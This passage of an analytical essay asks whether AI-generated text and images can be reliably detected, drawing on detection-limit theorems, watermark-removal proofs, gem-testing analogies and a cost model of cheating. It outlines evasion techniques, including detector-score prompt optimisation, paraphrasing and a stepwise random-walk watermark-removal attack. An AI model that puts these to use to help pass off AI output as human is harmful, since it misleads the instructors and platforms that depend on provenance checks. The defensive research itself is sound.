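The limit on detection is a theorem, so the disagreement is about whether the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate human writing more closely. They tested this on small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and on four sizes of the 2019 model GPT-2, after sorting its vocabulary into just five groups. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew. There is reason to expect this, according to *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), because training a language model consists of reducing the difference between its output and human text.

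That describes only the first stage of training, not the later training that gives each model its style. Detectors' results also help test the assumption, because TV can't be smaller than the gap between a detector's two rates. Desai and colleagues' results with Gemini 4 Carbon imply that TV was at least about 0.97 on their collections, even though language models had improved greatly since GPT-2.

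The same progress also improves detection. In 2024 GPT-4o correctly judged both who wrote the prose and who had the ideas in 27% of a sample of 860 documents, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy on this task correlated closely with general ability.

However, TV depends on which people and which AI output one compares. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. An evader can exploit this by training a model on one person's work. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Pangram caught only 3% of the output of models trained to imitate particular authors.

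That result shows that a good detector failed, but TV may still have been large. Ren and colleagues trained a new detector on examples of text written to fool an earlier one, and it easily separated such text from human text. In their experiments, mostly on scientific abstracts, this worked even for single sentences. Getting past a detector therefore doesn't necessarily make text more like human writing.

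### Judging many texts together

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small TV makes one text hard to judge, but not a collection. If all the texts come from one source, small differences add up. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}$$

where TV is the distance for a single text and AUROC is the accuracy the examiner wants. Halving the distance therefore makes the job four times as long, but as long as any difference remains, enough texts will reveal it.

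For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of a person's, and the posts are otherwise identical. TV is 0.1, and a detector looking at one post has an AUROC of only 0.55. With 100 posts from the same account, the detector can count how many contain the phrase, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. With 400 posts, it is above 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. When they gave a very simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

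The argument depends on three assumptions:

- One source wrote all the texts. A person who uses AI for every third post breaks this assumption.
- The texts are independent, or depend on one another only to a limited degree. Ten posts that repeat the same slogan provide little more evidence than one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related texts, but more of them are then needed.
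- The detector is the best one possible, which means that it knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each text. No real detector knows this.

These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a social media account that posts automatically all day, but much less so for a student who hands in one essay. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) compares the student's case to verifying who wrote a text without any earlier sample of the person's work.

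### Detectors that learn from what people submit

A company normally leaves a released detector unchanged until the next version, so an evader can keep rewriting a text until it passes. Ren and colleagues automated this with software that repeatedly improved a rewriting prompt using only a detector's scores. The Pangram detector caught 96.0% of ordinary AI abstracts but 27.0% of those written with such a prompt.

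They then built a detector that trains on the same texts it has to classify. In simplified form, it starts with known human texts and a batch of unlabeled new ones, then searches for a rule that accepts all the known human texts but as few of the new ones as possible. The resulting rule accepts new texts that resemble the known human writing and rejects groups of texts that share peculiarities. This method caught 93.3% of the text that had mostly evaded Pangram.

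The method works because many evaders use the same few models and tools, so their texts resemble one another. An instructor with 30 essays might not have enough of these texts, and an essay generated from an unusual prompt might not resemble any other in the class. The method also needs human samples that match current human writing. If those are out of date, it can start from known AI text instead and look for what differs, but this requires the AI text to stay the same. Ren and colleagues leave open how well any detector will work if human and AI writing converge and verified human samples become scarce.

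### Can every watermark be removed?

A watermark deliberately makes AI text different from human text, so it can keep the total variation distance (TV) between them high even if the model otherwise writes exactly like a person. But *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can be strong. A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the content clearly worse.

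Their proof describes an attack that works on any watermark:

1. Make a small random change, for instance by deleting a few words and having a weak model fill the gap.
2. Keep the change only if the result is at least as good as the original.
3. Repeat until the text no longer depends on where it started.

A watermark detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. A long random walk among good answers therefore almost certainly ends at one the detector doesn't flag.

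The evader must be able to judge quality reliably, make changes that often preserve it, and continue the random walk until the result no longer depends on the starting point. The evader doesn't need the secret key or a model as good as the one that wrote the text. The result has to match the original in quality but not in meaning, so the method suits a student who will accept any essay that gets the same grade better than it suits someone faking a photograph of a particular event.

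Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make watermarks easier to evade. In their thought experiment, someone asks a model for an essay that meets an arbitrary condition so strict that only one good essay satisfies it. A model that could comply would have no choice of words, so its text could not carry a watermark.

In practice the random walk works less well. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested it on three text watermarks with seven ways of changing the text. After up to 1,000 edits, they had language models identify which of two original texts each result came from. The models eventually got all 4,555 cases right, so the edits had not erased all traces of the original text. The best automatic judge of quality also matched human judges poorly, scoring about 77% on a measure that combines its two kinds of error. The attacks removed the watermark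 26% of the time, or about 10% when counting only cases where people agreed that the text had kept its quality.

These results are evidence against the claim that anyone can easily remove any watermark, but not against the theorem. A text can lose its watermark while its origin remains recognizable, so the mark may not survive even if edits are slow to erase signs of that origin. Automatic judges of quality have presumably improved since 2025, which makes one of the two assumptions easier to meet.

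### Can removal leave no trace?

Goonatilake and Ateniese found no remover with forensic stealth, but they proved that a perfect one is possible under idealized conditions.

Their proof divides a picture into content $s$, which the evader has to preserve, and detail $c$, which the evader may change slightly. Let $R_s$ be the distribution of detail in clean pictures with content $s$, and let $M_{k,s}$ be its distribution in pictures watermarked with key $k$. The remover replaces each detail $c$ with a new one drawn from a distribution $T_s(c,\cdot)$. It has to keep every change small enough, and for any set $A$ of details it has to satisfy

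$$\int M_{k,s}(dc)\,T_s(c,A) = R_s(A)$$

After the replacement, details therefore occur exactly as often as in clean pictures. If the content also has the same distribution in both groups, so do the pictures as a whole. TV is then 0, so no detector can do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power and the watermark's key.

A simple example shows that the conditions can all hold. Suppose each clean picture contains some invisible bits that are as random as coin flips, and a watermark works by choosing those bits. The remover resets each bit with a coin flip, which leaves the picture looking the same and makes the bits exactly as random as those in a clean picture.

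For real pictures, the evader would have to know what ordinary detail looks like in every possible scene and produce it without visibly changing the picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese don't know how to build a remover that does this. It would resemble the gem treatments that Nassau thought might leave no evidence because they match natural processes.

If "clean" pictures are ones the same generator makes with its watermark turned off, a perfect remover leaves an ordinary AI picture, which may still have the generator's own marks. To make it pass for a photograph, the evader would need to match the details of real photographs, and the generator's scenes would have to be as varied as the ones people photograph.

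### Why stones give examiners more to work with

The limit on detectors applies to gems too, but the total variation distance (TV) between natural and synthetic rubies depends on what the laboratory measures. Both kinds have the same refractive index, so measuring it alone gives a TV of about 0. Gallium gives a TV of at least 0.6 in the collection that Muhlmeister and colleagues analysed. Oxygen isotopes can add further evidence, and treatment barely changes them. Each new instrument measures a property that earlier ones missed.

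A file has no hidden layer of this kind, and a detector already has every bit, so better analysis can bring it closer to its limit but can't raise that limit. If an AI program and a camera produced exactly the same file, nothing in the file could show which one it came from. New evidence has to come from outside the file, such as from earlier drafts or a conversation with the author. Schnell compares this to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to identify a machine by asking it questions. An instructor who asks a student to defend an argument can also base each question on the last answer, whereas a detector has only the finished text.

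A file is also much easier to change than a stone. An evader can set any pixel to any value with almost no effort, while a treater can't rearrange the atoms in the middle of a ruby. This gives gem testers a practical advantage but not an absolute one, because a maker could add trace elements or use different water when growing the stone.

Gem laboratories also examine the original object, whereas a platform usually has a copy of an image, often one already compressed by other platforms. Compression can erase the marks that a detector needs. Signed capture partly makes up for this by recording evidence before anyone copies the file. Copying does not harm text, since every word survives. Digital copies also let a fact-checker send the same file to ten laboratories at once without risking damage to it.

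### Human writing is changing

The rubies in the ground formed long ago, and nothing synthetic gem makers do can change them. Gemologists' knowledge of the natural range can change, as when someone finds a deposit as unusual as Khitostrov, but a natural ruby collected decades ago is still a valid reference sample.

Human writing changes even without AI. Ren and colleagues tested an existing method that estimates how much of a collection AI wrote. After training on abstracts from 2010, the method estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. A detector that uses only old human samples can mistake newer human habits for signs of AI.

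People may now also be picking up writing habits from AI. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes in style broadly matched those made by a language model when it improved 3,000 human passages, but this could simply mean that many researchers used AI to edit their papers. *Style as a Confound* found that several detectors gave higher AI scores to supposedly human manuscripts from after ChatGPT's release, though some of those researchers may also have had help from a model.

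Speech is better evidence than writing that people's own language is changing, because few people consult a model during a conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words AI overuses were becoming more common in unscripted spoken English. It describes AI's influence as a plausible but unproven cause.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Geng and Trotta which found that some words associated with ChatGPT became less common in scientific papers again, while others kept spreading. Geng and Trotta think people are adapting by editing such words out. This makes lists of typical AI words unreliable, but it doesn't mean human and AI writing are converging overall.

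Verified samples of recent human writing are hard to get. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, and Carbon flagged 0.5% of them. Carbon may have wrongly flagged recent human writing, or Pangram may have missed text from a new model. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the journalists wrote the articles.

### Testing again later

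Once laboratories learned to detect General Electric's diamond treatment, they could identify treated diamonds that had already been sold. Someone who submits a disguised essay or picture takes the same risk, because others may keep a copy and test it when better detectors exist. The person disguising the work has to guess what those detectors will look for and can't change the saved copy later.

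Desai and colleagues show that later methods can reveal who wrote old text. They asked Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote each of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model didn't exist when the reviews were written, so the reviewers had no reason to disguise their style from it. Fable named the right person for 55% of the reviews, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

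This ability depends on how much of an author's writing a model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to name the author of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar writers, so most students would probably be hard to identify this way. But the example shows that a text can contain evidence for years before anyone can interpret that evidence.

Waiting for better detection methods doesn't help if an archive keeps only a compressed copy of a picture, because no later method can recover marks that the compression destroyed. A late finding may also be useless. Exposing a fake photograph a year after an election doesn't change the outcome, although a university can revoke a degree years after awarding it, and a ruby's owner still wants to know whether the stone is natural or synthetic.

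### Who evades, and whether it pays

A determined expert can evade the detectors in use today. The optimized prompts do this for text, and watermark removers do it for images when nobody checks for signs of removal. Evasion no longer takes much skill, because people can pay for a humanizer to do it.

Many people don't remove the signs of AI use from their writing, even though removal is possible. Pangram flagged about half (770 of 1,559) of the recent public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a detector set to a 0.01% false-positive rate flagged 23% to 41% of the prose in maths-heavy papers, depending on the field. Many of these authors probably had no reason to hide their use of AI, since it isn't generally forbidden. These counts leave out everyone who evaded detection, so they don't show what share of people remove the signs.

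Whether evasion pays depends on what someone has to lose. Suppose that passing off AI work is worth $G$ to a person, that getting caught costs $L$, and that the tools and effort for evading detection cost $c$. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, deception pays on average when

$$(1-p)G - pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G-c}{G+L}$$

A student might value a grade at \$100, stand to lose the equivalent of \$1,000 if caught, and pay \$10 for a humanizer. On average, the student gains from deception only if the chance of getting caught is below about 8%. If the humanizer reduces that chance to 4%, the average gain is \$46. If the possibility of later testing or an oral examination raises it to 10%, the student loses \$20 on average. Detection can therefore deter this student even if it misses nine evaders out of ten.

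By contrast, a spammer who earns \$10 from an account and can replace it for \$1 still makes money when the chance of getting caught is 90%. Threats of punishment barely affect spammers, though a platform can still limit the harm by removing their posts quickly. Severe punishments also harm wrongly accused students, who suffer the same penalty that deters cheats.

Evasion also takes a little time and slightly lowers quality. Five rounds of paraphrasing took Sadasivan and colleagues about 36 seconds per passage and cut detection of a text watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. That may be good enough for spam, but a student would have to check the facts again. Zhang and colleagues still think weak watermarks, which withstand only some kinds of editing, are useful because they make cheating and misinformation less convenient.

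A fine ruby can sell for enough to justify an expensive test. Testing text costs very little. In Desai and colleagues' comparison, checking 1,000 documents cost \$27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and \$376 with Pangram. Investigating the flagged documents is more expensive because it takes hours of an instructor's time, and there is no sale to cover that cost.

### The best case for each side

Pessimists argue that detection can fail even if human and AI writing remain different. An evader can test a text on a detector before submitting it, and one person's successful method quickly becomes a cheap product for everyone else. Detectors also have to keep false positives extremely rare, which makes them miss more AI text. On this view, the people who get caught will mostly be careless users and those who only asked AI to polish their prose, while people with more to hide buy a better tool. Detectors could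 keep their excellent scores on ordinary AI text and still fail at the job schools and platforms want them to do. The test in which detectors flagged many polished human abstracts but hardly any humanized AI ones suggests that this is already happening.

Defenders of detection can accept both theorems about watermark removal, which show that perfect evasion is possible, because nobody has built the perfect remover and the random walk usually fails in practice. An examiner has to find only one difference between an evader's output and ordinary content, so the evader has to match ordinary content in every way that anyone might later measure. New detectors trained on evaders' output usually recognized it easily. The clearest exception in the image studies is the remover DiffPure, whose output mostly escaped detection at a very strict threshold even after such training.

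To test whether detection is a losing race, one can train a new detector on plenty of a new tool's output and recent human work of the same kind, then see whether it can tell them apart. This is a better test than running an old detector on the new tool, since both sides expect the old detector to fail. If newly trained detectors began to fail as models improved, that would be good evidence that TV is shrinking. Ren and colleagues' results from June 2026 show no sign of this for scientific abstracts, so for now evaders are mostly exploiting how slowly detectors learn.
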